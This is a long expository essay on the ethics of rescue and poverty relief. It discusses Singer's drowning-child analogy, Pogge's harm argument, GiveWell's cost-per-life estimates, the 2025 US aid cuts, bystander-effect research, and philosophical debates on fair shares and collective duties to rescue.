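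Under the agreement, the cabin owner can fairly complain about everyone who should be helping to pay for a lifeguard, but the agreement gives her much less reason to ignore the children. People making the agreement would want a rule for what to do if the fund were empty, and they would consider how likely they were to need it. At an ordinary pond, as Alexander says, someone involved has an even chance of being the rescuer or the child. In a year at the cabin, 8,760 children float past one owner. Anyone who did not know whether she would be the owner or one of the children would want the owner to save far more than one child a day. She would let the owner sleep, since an exhausted rescuer may save nobody, but would give up a great many of the owner's free evenings for a better chance of surviving.

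Alexander also argues that the terms should be light because rich people could break the agreement once they knew they were rich. This is a good reason to set a public standard that people will follow, as Singer does when he accepts a lower one than his argument requires. But it does not permit an owner who could easily save a second child to leave him in the water, since she cannot excuse herself by predicting her own refusal. The agreement therefore explains why we might be lenient with her, but the limit it justifies depends on how many children there are. If one floated past each week, she could save them all and keep nearly all her time, but if 24 came each day, she would have to give up most of it until somebody paid for a lifeguard.

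## Is giving to fight poverty like pulling a child out of a pond?

The passer-by at the pond had no part in the child's fall and can be sure of saving her. Singer treats a well-off donor as in much the same position. Some critics reply that affluent people helped to cause the poverty, and others doubt that donations relieve it.

### Pogge's charge

The German philosopher Thomas Pogge, in *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right* (2007), argues that citizens of rich countries, through their governments, help to impose rules on the world economy that foreseeably keep people poor, although other feasible rules would not. He therefore does not see these citizens as innocent bystanders. He attributes about 18 million deaths a year, roughly a third of all human deaths, to causes connected with poverty, and thinks that minor changes in the rules could prevent most of them. By his figures, 2.7 billion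 people lived on less than $2 a day in 2001, and an extra 0.9 per cent of the world's output would have lifted them all above that line.

Many of Pogge's examples concern trade. Rich countries protect their own farmers with tariffs and subsidies while pressing poor countries to open their markets. International patent rules keep cheap copies of new medicines from patients who cannot afford the originals. Pogge proposes paying inventors in proportion to how much disease their medicines prevent, so that they would want other firms to copy the drugs and sell them cheaply.

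Pogge believes that ignoring people whom one could easily save is profoundly wrong, but he sets the duty to save them aside. He wants an argument that even a libertarian would have to accept, so he relies only on the negative duty not to harm. Such a duty can still require action. Suppose your neighbour agrees to water your garden while you are away, and then lets the plants die. She had no duty to agree, but everyone has a negative duty not to make a commitment and then break it. Once she has agreed, she can respect that duty only by watering the garden. Similarly, Pogge thinks, people may help to impose an economic order only if they also ensure, as far as is reasonably possible, that those living under it can meet their basic needs.

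He does not need to trace particular deaths to particular rules. We can say that Stalin's economic policies killed 7 to 10 million people in the Soviet famine of the early 1930s, even though no historian can say which of the victims would have lived under other policies.

### Worse off than what?

If the global order harms the poor, they must be worse off than they would be in some other situation, and Pogge's critics ask which one. Risse, in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, compares the present with the past. In 1820 three-quarters of the world's people lived on less than the equivalent of $1 a day, but by the early 2000s, when he wrote, about a fifth did. Life expectancy in developing countries rose from 44 to 64 in the second half of the twentieth century. Risse thinks we can't compare the present with a world that Europeans had never colonised, because nobody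 can know what that world would be like. He concludes that, as far as we can tell, the global order has greatly benefited the poor.

Pogge answers that an improvement on the past proves very little. Black Americans were better off under segregation than they would have been under slavery, but segregation still harmed them. Risse agrees that it did, but says that one can identify the people who oppressed others in the American South, and that nobody has identified a comparable wrong in the global order.

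In a reply to Risse, Pogge compares the present with a minimally just order, one that fulfils human rights as far as reasonably possible. He adds in *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties* that today's citizens are responsible only for the recent design of the rules. So two centuries of progress do not rebut his charge.

Patten argues in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?* that this comparison leads to a dilemma. A just order might be one with fair rules, such as equal cuts in tariffs and no farm subsidies. Even a libertarian would find it hard to deny that countries harm the poor when they use their power to rig the rules. But fair rules would not end poverty, because governments can neglect their poorest citizens even when other countries trade with them fairly. Under the negative duty, people who remained poor would have no claim on the rich.

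Alternatively, a just order might be one in which nobody is needlessly destitute. Patten imagines two countries, Rich and Poor, that trade on equal terms. Some people in Poor cannot meet their basic needs, but could if Poor were allowed to protect its industries and Rich were not. On this view, Rich harms these people by insisting on equal terms, even if Poor's wealthy citizens could solve the problem through reforms at home. Patten concludes that Pogge has merely relabelled a duty to help as a duty not to harm.

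This objection is strong, but it weakens some of Pogge's examples more than others. When a government stops a factory from selling a cheap medicine to a dying patient, or a farmer from selling cotton to a willing buyer, it interferes with people who would otherwise help themselves. Almost anyone would see that as harm. Pogge's case is much weaker when he objects only that the rules could be more generous.

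It is also hard to say how much poverty the rules cause. Some poor countries have grown quickly under them, which suggests that domestic institutions matter a great deal. In *"Assisting" the Global Poor*, Pogge compares the world to a classroom, where pupils' results differ because their abilities do, but also depend on the quality of the teacher. The comparison shows that poverty can have a global cause as well as local ones, but not how large the global cause is.

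### Between the bystander and the culprit

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland take a position between Singer's and Pogge's. According to Barry's *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty*, a summary of their 2016 book, they deny that affluent people are typically like a careless driver who has run someone over. But affluent people may *enable* poverty, for example when their governments sell arms to a dictator who uses them against his own people.

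Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, explains why someone who enables harm owes more than a bystander. A dictator's victims would have been better off if the arms dealer who supplied him had never been there, but a drowning child would be no better off without the passer-by. Barry treats a firm that pays desperate people a pittance more like the passer-by, because those people would be no better off without the firm. Harb and Leland (2019), in *Exploiting disadvantage as causing harm*, disagree, arguing that exploiting people is itself a way of harming them.

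These distinctions affect how much people must give up. On Barry and Øverland's view, someone who could merely help must make a moderate sacrifice, and a larger one if he has repeatedly failed to help before. They rank enabling harm between allowing it and doing it, and this ranking applies to making amends too. In Barry's example, a person who carelessly knocks somebody into a pool must make very large sacrifices to get her out, but a bystander who carelessly failed to warn her need not. So if Pogge is right, the teacher who has already paid for thirty rescues may not have given enough, because she might still owe compensation for her part in the harm.

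Pogge's argument would also change who owes help, and to whom. Unlike a duty of rescue, a duty of redress falls only on those who took part in a wrong, and they owe it to the people they wronged. A rich man whose country had no influence on trade rules would owe no redress, while a voter of modest means who had campaigned for tariffs on African crops would owe some. Pogge also holds the ruling elites of most poor countries responsible.

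Redress would have to begin with changing the rules. Pogge thinks this would also achieve more for the money each affluent family gives up. Suppose that a reform costs every affluent family $900 a year and brings $300 to each of several hundred million poor families. An affluent family that gave away $900 on its own could bring $300 to only three poor families.

But a single voter hardly ever affects trade policy, so the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith doubts that ordinary citizens contribute to poverty at all. Barry replies with an example in which ten people vote on whether to hire a thug to break a rival's legs. Eight vote in favour, so no single vote was needed, but all eight are surely responsible for the broken legs. This is a good answer about people who support a harmful policy, but it does not apply to those who opposed it, and Barry agrees that they need not share the blame. He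 and Øverland add that people who are unsure whether they have contributed to poverty should not demand the standard of proof used in criminal courts, because paying too little is a worse mistake than paying too much.

Pogge hoped that more people would act against poverty if they understood their part in it. Flade, Messer and Imhoff (2024), in *Confronting Consumers' Complicity*, tested a version of this idea in seven experiments on sweatshops, with more than 2,700 participants in all. Some participants read about people who had bought goods from sweatshops, and others about people who had seen somebody else buy them. Participants thought that *other* people had a moderately stronger duty to help the workers if those people had bought the goods. But buying the goods themselves made little or no difference to how obliged participants felt to help, partly because they felt fairly obliged even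 as bystanders. Pogge's argument may therefore be less useful for persuading people than he hoped, whether or not it is sound.

### What it costs to save a life

The passer-by is also certain to succeed, and he knows what he will have to give up. Donors have to rely on estimates, and the best-known ones come from GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the cost of saving a life at between $3,500 and $5,500, based on money it directed to four programmes from 2022 to 2024.

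| Programme | Cost of each item or treatment | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Malaria medicine in the rainy season | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash for parents who have infants vaccinated | $146 per vaccinated infant | $4,500 |
| Mosquito nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

Saving a life with $6 bed nets costs far more than $6, because most people who sleep under one would have survived without it. GiveWell's *Why is it so expensive to save lives?* (2021) works through the calculation using older prices. A donation of $4,500 bought about 1,000 nets. People used 795 of them, which protected 1,431 people. About 12 of those people would normally die each year, and the nets reduced that number to 11.4. Over the life of the nets, this saved about 1.3 lives. GiveWell then lowered the figure to about one, because somebody else might have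 paid for some of the nets.

That last adjustment can be very large. In 2026 GiveWell announced its biggest grant so far, $276 million for about 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It assumed that half of the nets would have reached people anyway, and still expected the grant to prevent about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 per death prevented.

Nobody can observe a death that did not happen, so all these figures depend on trials, surveys and a good deal of judgement. GiveWell says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it will give a range for the most important inputs and sometimes run the whole calculation many times with different values. It expects the results to be a reminder of how uncertain its totals are.

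The analogy can survive this uncertainty. If the passer-by had only one chance in ten of reaching the child in time, he would still have to try, since he would be risking only a suit. Even if saving a life really cost $15,000, about three times GiveWell's estimate, someone who gave $6,000 a year would still save a life every two and a half years.

### Help that passes through many hands

Leif Wenar argued in *Poverty Is No Pond* (2011) that donors know far less about the effects of what they do than the passer-by at the pond does. Their money passes through a charity, its local staff and perhaps a government ministry, and it may harm people they never hear about. A foreign project can hire nurses away from public clinics, and free food can lower the price that local farmers get for their crops. The people who run a project also usually answer to its donors. If a charity's new well breaks,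 the villagers cannot vote the charity out or switch to another provider.

Larry Temkin, who had long urged people to give, developed similar worries in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022). After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed refugees in camps across the border, around Goma. The men who had carried out the killing controlled many of these camps and took supplies. Temkin also draws on the economist Angus Deaton, who argues that a government with plenty of foreign money has less need to raise taxes, and so less reason to care what its citizens want. Aid can be large enough for this to matter. Risse reports that in 1993 it averaged 11.5 per cent of national income in sub-Saharan Africa, and 40 per cent in Tanzania. The Marshall Plan, which helped to rebuild Europe after the Second World War, gave its recipients less than 2.5 per cent a year.

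In a pond case with these features, the passer-by cannot swim and has to pay a man on the bank to fetch the child. The man usually brings her out, but he sometimes knocks other children in on the way. Before paying him, the passer-by would want to know how often this happens.

Singer can reply that donors should choose their charities carefully. Some aid, such as vitamin A capsules, is of little use to a militia, and researchers have tested GiveWell's recommended programmes in trials. A $276 million grant spread over three years is also a tiny part of the Congo's national income, and would do little to reduce its government's dependence on taxpayers.

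These replies answer worries about theft and waste better than worries about slow effects on a whole country. A trial that compares villages with and without nets can detect fewer deaths, but not a gradual decline in a health ministry's efforts. Pogge notes that the effects of a single project disappear among everything else happening in a country. Still, for a net programme to do more harm than good in terms of lives, these hidden effects would have to kill more people than the nets save, which is a lot to assume without evidence. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing might worry even if the hidden effects killed fewer people than the nets save, because on that view saving one person does not simply make up for harming another.

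### The American aid cuts of 2025

In January 2025 President Trump froze most American foreign aid. By March the government had cancelled 83 per cent of the programmes of USAID, its main aid agency, and on 1 July the agency stopped delivering aid.

Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated the consequences in *The Lancet* that summer. They compared 133 countries from 2001 to 2021 and found that, after allowing for other differences between them, high USAID funding was associated with death rates 15 per cent lower overall and 32 per cent lower among children under five. They then simulated deaths up to 2030 with and without the cuts, and estimated that the cuts would cause about 14 million extra deaths, with a range from 8.5 to 19.7 million, including about 4.5 million among children under five.

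Brooke Nichols, a health researcher at Boston University, instead estimated, programme by programme, how many people had lost a service and how many of them would die without it. By November 2025 her total had reached about 600,000 deaths, two-thirds of them children.

Both results come from models, not counts of actual deaths. The *Lancet* estimate is particularly open to doubt, because countries that received a lot of American money often received help from other donors too, and some were improving anyway. Its 14 million deaths over six years is about 2.3 million a year. USAID managed about $40 billion a year before the cuts, so the estimate implies roughly one life saved for every $17,000, three to five times what GiveWell's programmes need. That figure is possible but probably optimistic, since much of the money was not for health. Even a tenth of the estimate would be 1.4 million deaths.

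It is disputed whether the United States killed these people or only stopped saving them. It did not give anyone malaria, and in that respect it resembles the man who phones his accountant to stop a payment to a poor village, and who seems only to let the villagers die. The dispute arises because both the United States and the man remove a barrier to harm.

Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, thinks that whether removing a protection does harm or only allows it depends on whose protection it is, as in the case of the safety net. Suppose Victor is trapped in the path of a boulder and a parked car is shielding him. On this view, Bob does harm if he drives off in Victor's car, but only allows it if he takes his own. Even if Bob has been bitten by a snake and must get to hospital at once, Woollard thinks he may take his own car but not Victor's. Barry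 says Bob enables the death in both cases, but agrees that taking Victor's car is worse. So on either view, it matters whether the people who lost American aid had any claim to it apart from needing it.

Some had a better claim than others. A government that does not renew a grant when it runs out is much like Bob in his own car. But *The New York Times* reported in January 2025 that officials had told clinics to stop handing out HIV drugs already on their shelves. A waiver soon allowed much of this treatment to resume, at least on paper. Even if the drugs still belonged to the United States, stopping a nurse from giving them to a patient is much more like driving off in Victor's car.

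Many patients and governments had also come to rely on the aid. People with HIV need treatment for life, and the United States had been paying for it on a large scale since 2003. In 2025 alone, it stopped helping, but over the whole period it behaved more like Pogge's neighbour, who took on the garden and then stopped watering when it was too late for anyone else to take over. Barry asks whether the victims would have been better off if the agent had never been there, and the answer differs between patients. Without American aid, many would have died years earlier, but some would have received treatment from their own governments or another donor.

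The way the United States cut aid may therefore be easier to condemn than its decision to spend less. A donor who says now that she will cancel next year's payment gives the charity time to replace her. A similar concern helps explain the common law's exception for people who abandon a rescue halfway, since others may have stayed on the bank when they saw the rescuer go in. Foreign aid was only about 1 per cent of federal spending, so the United States could have wound down its programmes over two or three years at little cost, and other governments could have taken over some of the clinics in that time.

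## How much must one rescuer do when the others do nothing?

When the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025, other rich countries had to decide whether to cover its share as well as their own. A passer-by at a pond faces a similar decision when others could also save the child but do nothing. The textbook case has only one possible rescuer, so the problem does not arise. In real emergencies other people are often present, and psychologists have studied for more than half a century how their presence affects whether anyone helps.

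### What bystanders do

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York. The *New York Times* reported that 38 witnesses had watched and that none had called the police. Later researchers have questioned that account, but it led to an experiment. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) tested whether people are slower to help when they think others could help instead.

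They told students at New York University, most of them women, that they would discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a small room, supposedly to spare her embarrassment, and only one microphone worked at a time. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. His microphone went dead about two minutes into that turn. Some students believed that only they could hear him. Others believed that one or four other students could hear him too, but had no way to find out what those students were doing.

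| Bystanders who could hear the seizure | Each one's chance of reporting it before it ended | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one would report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies a formula from the paper. If each of *n* people helps with probability *p*, whatever the rest do, the chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For five people who are each 31 per cent likely to help, that is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent. Each person was much less likely to help in a larger group, but by the end of the seizure the victim's chance of getting help was about the same. He would have had to wait longer, though, and such a delay could kill a drowning child. After 45 seconds he had about an even chance of help from a single bystander and none from five.

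Darley and Latané called their explanation diffusion of responsibility. A lone witness knows that any help must come from her, while in a group the pressure to act and the blame for not acting are shared by everybody. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students in the larger groups said that the presence of others had not affected what they did, though the results suggest that it had.

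In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), Fischer, Krueger and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly modest effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise these faster. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, a man turned violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6 per cent of those with company did. When he was large, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

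Evidence from real conflicts is more encouraging. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. On average 16 bystanders were present, and just under four of them tried to calm things down, for example by pulling an aggressor away. At least one bystander did so in 91 per cent of the conflicts, and each extra bystander raised the odds of this by about 10 per cent. The 91 per cent figure is generous because it includes mild quarrels and counts a calming gesture as help. The study also did not test whether each bystander would have been more willing to act alone. But its findings are compatible with the laboratory results, since a victim can still get help when most of the crowd does nothing.

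The students on the intercom could hope that somebody else had gone for help. That is a weak excuse when going for help is so easy, but someone who can see that nobody else is helping doesn't have even that excuse.

### Five swimmers and five people drowning

Several philosophers have discussed a case in which five people are drowning and five swimmers are close enough to save them. A fair division would be one rescue each. Four of the swimmers understand what is happening but walk away. The fifth, Nora, stays and can save all five people. This would demand more of her than a single rescue, but the burden would still be reasonable.

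According to Singer, she must save all five. On his principles, she must save each person unless she would lose too much by doing so, and the others' departure only means that more people still need her. He accepts that people feel less guilty about doing nothing when those around them do nothing too, but he denies that this changes what they ought to do.

The argument for giving only £5 to the refugees claims that £5 from everyone would be enough and that nobody need give more than others in the same position. Singer pointed out that the first claim supports only a conditional conclusion, that nobody need give more than £5 *if* everyone gives it. Suppose the refugees need £1 million and 200,000 people could each give £5. If only 20,000 people give £5, they will raise £100,000, a tenth of what the refugees need.

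The second claim is also questionable, because it can be read in two ways. It is true if it means that my duty is no greater than the duty of others like me, but perhaps each of us ought to give £50 when most people give nothing. If it means that I need not give more than other people actually give, then I owe nothing whenever they give nothing. The argument needs a further premise, that what each person owes depends on what would be enough if everyone did their part. Singer's reply does not refute that premise, and the philosopher Liam Murphy has defended a version of it.

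### A fair share and no more

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Murphy argues that utilitarianism goes wrong by requiring people who do their part to make up for those who don't, rather than by demanding too much of people in general. He thinks of helping others as a project that everyone shares. A person's fair share is what she would have to contribute if everyone able to help did so, and Murphy holds that nobody has to do more than this because others do less. *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes him: "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share."

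Nora must therefore save one person, and may then stop if each further rescue would take another swim. Murphy limits how much she must sacrifice, not how many people she must save, so she would have to tow in all five if she could do it with the effort of a single rescue. Richard Arneson made this result look worse with a case in which a hundred people are drowning, and Mel and ninety-nine others are standing beside a hundred life preservers. If the others do nothing, Murphy's limit lets Mel throw one life preserver and leave the rest on the ground.

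*Fairness and Fair Shares* (Horton 2011) says that Murphy accepts the same result for two passers-by, John and Jane, and two drowning children. On Murphy's view, if John refuses to save one child, Jane need not save both. Horton finds this very hard to believe, but does not conclude that fairness is irrelevant. He compares Jane to a prisoner who has done a month's extra work for extra rations, and whom the warden then tells to work a second month. The warden can't make this fair by treating every prisoner the same way. In Horton's view, it is likewise unfair to leave Jane with John's work, even if everyone in her position would have to do it.

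Horton, though, thinks unfairness counts for very little when the extra rescue is easy and a life is at stake. As the extra sacrifice grows, the unfairness counts for more and may eventually excuse someone from doing what she would otherwise have to do. This is a more plausible way to use the idea of a fair share. Suppose the teacher who may have to give up £6,000 a year for rescues would need to give only £600 if all well-off people contributed. Murphy would let her stop at £600. Horton would expect her to give well beyond that while the sacrifices were small, but might let her stop before £6,000.

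### Whose fault is the unfairness?

Nora can complain that she is doing other people's work, but Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, argues that the unfairness comes from the four swimmers who left, not from the principle that requires her to save the people they abandoned. The four wrong both the people in the water and Nora, on whom they dump their burdens. Finley agrees with the philosopher Anja Karnein that this unfairness does not reduce what Nora owes to the victims. It instead affects what the four owe to Nora, such as compensation.

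Finley gives a real example from 2013, when a boat carrying about 500 migrants from Libya caught fire and sank near the Italian island of Lampedusa, killing more than 300. Italy sent its navy to search for boats in trouble. Finley says people credit the operation with some 200,000 rescues in the year it ran. Italy found the cost too high and asked the rest of the European Union to share it. Critics accused the EU operation that replaced Italy's of putting border control before rescue. Italy's complaint against its partners was fair, but it did not justify leaving anyone in the sea.

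L. Jonathan Cohen, an early defender of the fair-share limit, worried that a duty to take up the slack would tempt people to leave the work to those with more sensitive consciences. Finley answers that anyone who gives in to this temptation still does wrong, but admits that this doesn't settle whether more people would give in. Darley and Latané's experiment gives the worry some support, since the students helped less when they thought that others might. But the worry gives Nora little reason to let four people drown, because they would die to teach a lesson to the swimmers who left.

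Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, puts need before fairness whenever people are in desperate trouble. She thinks only an unreasonable burden can excuse someone from helping, and that unfairness alone doesn't make an otherwise reasonable burden unreasonable. She does not extend this to every shared task. If a lecturer fails to mark his exams, for example, his colleagues need not mark them. She also points out that our negative duties already depend on what other people do wrong. You may normally pass a thirsty person a glass of water, but not if you have just seen someone poison it.

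Stemplowska gives a further argument, which she credits to Victor Tadros. Ten adults are at a lake where ten children are drowning, and one adult saves all ten children without noticeable sacrifice. If each adult's duty were fixed at one rescue, the other nine would still have a duty to save a child, though no child was left to save. This is a good objection to a share that never changes, but it is less effective against Murphy's limit. *Give Till It Hurts?* states that limit only as a rule that a person's burden must not *grow* because others fail to comply, so Murphy can let the burden shrink when others do more.

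Murphy has more difficulty with her point that many people need help only because somebody else did wrong. Nobody thinks we may ignore orphans because their parents were killed by a murderer rather than a disease. So other people's wrongdoing can increase what we have to do, and Murphy must explain why their refusal to help should be the exception.

### The damaged car and the idle lifeguard

David Miller agrees with Murphy that Nora owes only one rescue as a matter of justice, but he doesn't think she may then go home. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, he argues that the five swimmers at first hold the duty together and must divide it fairly. Each then owes one rescue, which the victim has a right to and which others may enforce. Once the other four have left, Nora has a strong reason to save the remaining people, and often a humanitarian duty to do so. She would be at fault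 for ignoring this duty, but in general others may not force her to carry it out, and the people she left could not claim that she had wronged them.

Miller compares Nora with Charles, who borrows Mary's car together with Ben. They accidentally damage it, and each owes half the repair cost. If Ben refuses to pay, Charles does not also owe Ben's half, though he may pay it out of kindness. Miller argues that the four swimmers likewise cannot transfer their duties to Nora by neglecting them.

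The comparison works well for debts, but Nora's position differs from Charles's. Mary can wait and pursue Ben for the money, while a drowning person has only a few minutes. Charles also owes his half because he and Ben damaged the car, which leaves a bill for them to divide. Nora, who has damaged nothing, had to save the first person because he was in danger and she could easily help, and the same is true of the other four. Miller replies that danger and ability are not enough to give someone a right to be rescued. Something must connect the victim to this particular rescuer, and when others are equally close, nothing singles her out. But the other swimmers have now gone. The people in the water depend on Nora as completely as the child in the pond depends on a lone passer-by, and Miller himself uses that kind of dependence to explain why the child has a right to be rescued.

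His other comparison is with a lifeguard who insists on finishing his lunch while someone drowns. If you swim out instead, Miller says, you act on a humanitarian duty. You may force the lifeguard to go, if you can, but he may not force you. This is convincing about you and the lifeguard, because he took the job, but less convincing about the person in the water. If you hear someone drowning and go back to your book, that person surely has a complaint against you, though a bigger one against the lifeguard. Miller is also unsure whether a non-swimmer on the beach could force you to go when the lifeguard won't. He allows that there may be exceptions when the burden is minimal and the benefit very great. Most of the rescues people have in mind when they think about the pond fit that description.

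Miller has another reason to distinguish the two kinds of duty. If Nora owed all five rescues as a matter of justice, those she failed to save could demand compensation from her just as they could from the four who did nothing, and he finds this repugnant. But even if she wronged them, we need not treat her like the others. They could claim first from the four swimmers who left, and Nora could recover from those four anything she had to pay.

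Stemplowska takes the opposite view of enforcement, holding that a duty to take up the slack is always enforceable when people are in desperate need. Her example is a state that has accepted its fair share of refugees while others refuse. She thinks that even one of the refusing states may force that state to accept more, if the refugees will otherwise get no help. Similarly, one of the swimmers who left the beach could threaten Nora to make her go back in. He would wrong her, and she could claim compensation for both the extra work and the threat, but she would owe it to the people drowning not to resist. Most people would resent taking orders from someone who refuses to help, but allowing Nora to resist while four people drown seems worse.

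### A thousand guests

In *More Drowning Children*, Scott Alexander imagines a case in which there is no hope that the others will help. You are the caterer at a convention of sociopathic jerks, and you are on the lawn with 1,000 guests when a child starts to drown in the lake. In a poll at the last session, all the guests agreed that they would not help in a case like this. Alexander thinks that the guests "might as well be furniture" and that you must obviously go in.

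Murphy's limit fits this case badly. If all 1,001 people were willing to help, you would probably not have to enter the water, and your fair share might be a thousandth of the cost of cleaning the rescuer's clothes. Murphy could reply that the group would have had to choose someone and might have chosen you, but the group has not chosen anyone.

Miller rejects the comparison with furniture. The people who stand by are inert only because they choose to be, and he thinks it would be odd to work out your duties without taking account of others who are subject to the same moral requirements. In his view, principles of justice set out what each of us should do on the assumption that others will follow them too. He makes exceptions if the others are unaware of the danger or paralysed by fear, or if they wish the victims harm, in which case a rescuer may treat them as obstacles or tools.

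Under these exceptions, all five victims would apparently have had a right to Nora's help if her four companions had been frozen with fear or had hated the people in the water. Because the four couldn't be bothered, only one victim has that right. It is hard to believe that a drowning man's right to Nora's help depends on why somebody else is walking away, which he may not even know.

Miller is right that the guests differ from furniture in some ways, since the caterer can shout at them, shame them, threaten them and later bill them for his suit. He should certainly start by shouting, but if none of them moves, he has to go in himself.

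## Can a group have a duty that none of its members could carry out alone?

The caterer on the lawn can save the child by himself, whatever the thousand guests do, but some rescues need several people. Suppose a swimmer is drowning half a mile out, too far for anyone to reach by swimming. Four strangers on the beach can see her and have a rowing boat beside them. Any three could row it out in time and at no risk, but two could not. None of the four wants to bother, and each knows that the others feel the same, so they all stay on the beach and the swimmer drowns.

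Each of the four seems to have a complete excuse, because she could not have rowed the boat alone, the others would have refused to help, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If the excuse works for one of them, it works for all, and then nobody did wrong, although they could easily have saved the woman who died. Many philosophers conclude that the four had a collective duty, meaning a duty that several people hold together and not simply each alone.

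### Held's subway passengers

The American philosopher Virginia Held defended this kind of view in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). She imagined strangers in a subway carriage who watch one person beat another to death. If two or more had tackled the attacker, they would very probably have stopped him without being seriously injured. She thought we would hold the strangers responsible for failing to act as a group. In other cases, she thought, a random collection of people might be responsible for failing to organise itself.

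The main objection is that only an agent can have a duty. A state or a company may count as an agent because it has a settled way of making decisions, but the passengers are an unstructured group without one. In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher (2013) therefore denies that they had a duty as a group and holds that they are to blame as individuals.

In *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, Björnsson (2019) explains that such a group has no values or plans of its own with which to control itself. It also has no beliefs of its own, and we don't normally expect someone to deal with a danger if, through no fault of hers, she has no beliefs about it. Bill Wringe has replied that a group can have duties as long as it is *capable* of organising itself in the right way, as the four strangers are. Björnsson answers that Wringe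 must still explain why groups can do without features that every other bearer of duties needs.

Björnsson thinks a group's duties depend on what morality demands of its members. In one of his examples, several children are drifting out to sea, and their parents could save them all in a lifeboat. But the boat looks leaky, and parents who tried it might lose the chance to swim out to their own children. We can't demand that any parent take that risk, so the parents together don't seem to have a duty to use the boat.

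### What each person owes depends on the others

In Björnsson's main example, the lifeboat is sound. A sudden wind carries fifteen children out to sea on their air mattresses. Each of the three adults on the beach has a child among them and could swim out and save one child, but any two adults could launch the lifeboat and save all fifteen. Björnsson thinks the adults ought to save all the children, however willing or unwilling they are. What each adult individually ought to do, however, changes with the willingness of the others. The same reasoning gives these results for the four strangers and their boat:

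| How many of the four are willing to row | Who has an individual duty to row |
|---|---|
| Four | Nobody in particular, since any three will do |
| Three | Each of the willing, since the fourth person will not replace them |
| Two | Each of the unwilling, since either could complete the crew |
| One or none | Nobody, since no single change of mind would complete the crew |

In every case, the four still seem to have a duty to save the swimmer. That duty can't simply consist of each person's duty to row, because nobody has a duty to row when fewer than two people are willing.

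The group's duty might instead consist of each person's duty to row if that would make a difference. Björnsson gives two reasons against this. Somebody alone on the beach would have the same conditional duty, but she plainly has no duty to get the boat to the swimmer. And when all four refuse, none of them breaks the conditional duty, since no one person's rowing would have made a difference.

### Getting organised

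The philosopher Stephanie Collins accepts that only agents can have duties, so on her view the four strangers have no duty to save the swimmer. In a 2013 paper, she discussed beachgoers who can reach a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain, and argued that each has a duty to take steps towards turning them into a group that can make decisions. On our beach, each stranger ought to call out, propose a crew and agree to a plan. Once they have done this, the new group has a duty to row out. A group doesn't need a constitution or committee to make decisions. In *Group Duties* (2019), Collins counts friends who talk over which way to snowboard down a mountain as a group that can decide.

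Hindriks (2019), in *The Duty to Join Forces*, similarly tells each person to approach the others, convince them to contribute, and then make a coordinated effort. But he thinks the duty to prevent the harm belongs to the people together, even if they never become a single agent. He would replace the rule that only agents can have duties with one that allows collections of agents to have them too.

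This is good practical advice, since people find it harder to leave a rescue to others when someone shouts "You two, take an oar". But Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, asks what Collins can say if all the beachgoers are lazy. If a person can expect to achieve nothing by trying to organise the others, it is hard to see why she must try. In real life people are rarely so sure, and shouting takes almost no effort, so this excuse would seldom work. In our case, though, each of the four knows that the others will refuse, so what went wrong can't be that they failed to try to organise one another.

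### Acting together without becoming a group agent

In 2011 a motorcyclist lay trapped under a burning car after a collision. The first passers-by who tried to lift the car were too few, but more people joined in, and eventually eight of them raised it and saved his life. Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Joint Moral Duties*, uses this rescue to argue that strangers can act jointly without creating a new agent, just as two people can dance together. If they can act jointly, she argues, they can also have a joint duty to do so. The individuals themselves hold this duty together, and each has a duty to do her part.

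On this view, the four strangers have a joint duty to save the swimmer. We can therefore blame them for her death, and not merely for failing to talk to one another. We can also blame a stranger who leaves before she knows whether enough others will row, because she has failed to do her part even if the other three save the swimmer.

Schwenkenbecher thinks that joint duties are rare. People have one only if they can communicate, if it is fairly obvious what each has to do, and if they can succeed without any necessary helper making a disproportionate sacrifice. She weighs each person's sacrifice separately, so the rowers could not refuse on the grounds that their blisters added up to a great deal of pain. A psychologist in China and a dairy farmer in southern France who have never heard of each other can't have a joint duty. For similar reasons, she denies that all humanity has a joint duty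 to end poverty.

But she also excuses a person from contributing if there is good reason to believe that too few others will. This is sensible when one person is willing to help and the others are not. On our beach, though, it excuses all four people, because each can cite the unwillingness of the other three. The philosopher Robert Goodin has warned against excusing people merely because they are all badly motivated.

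### Being ready

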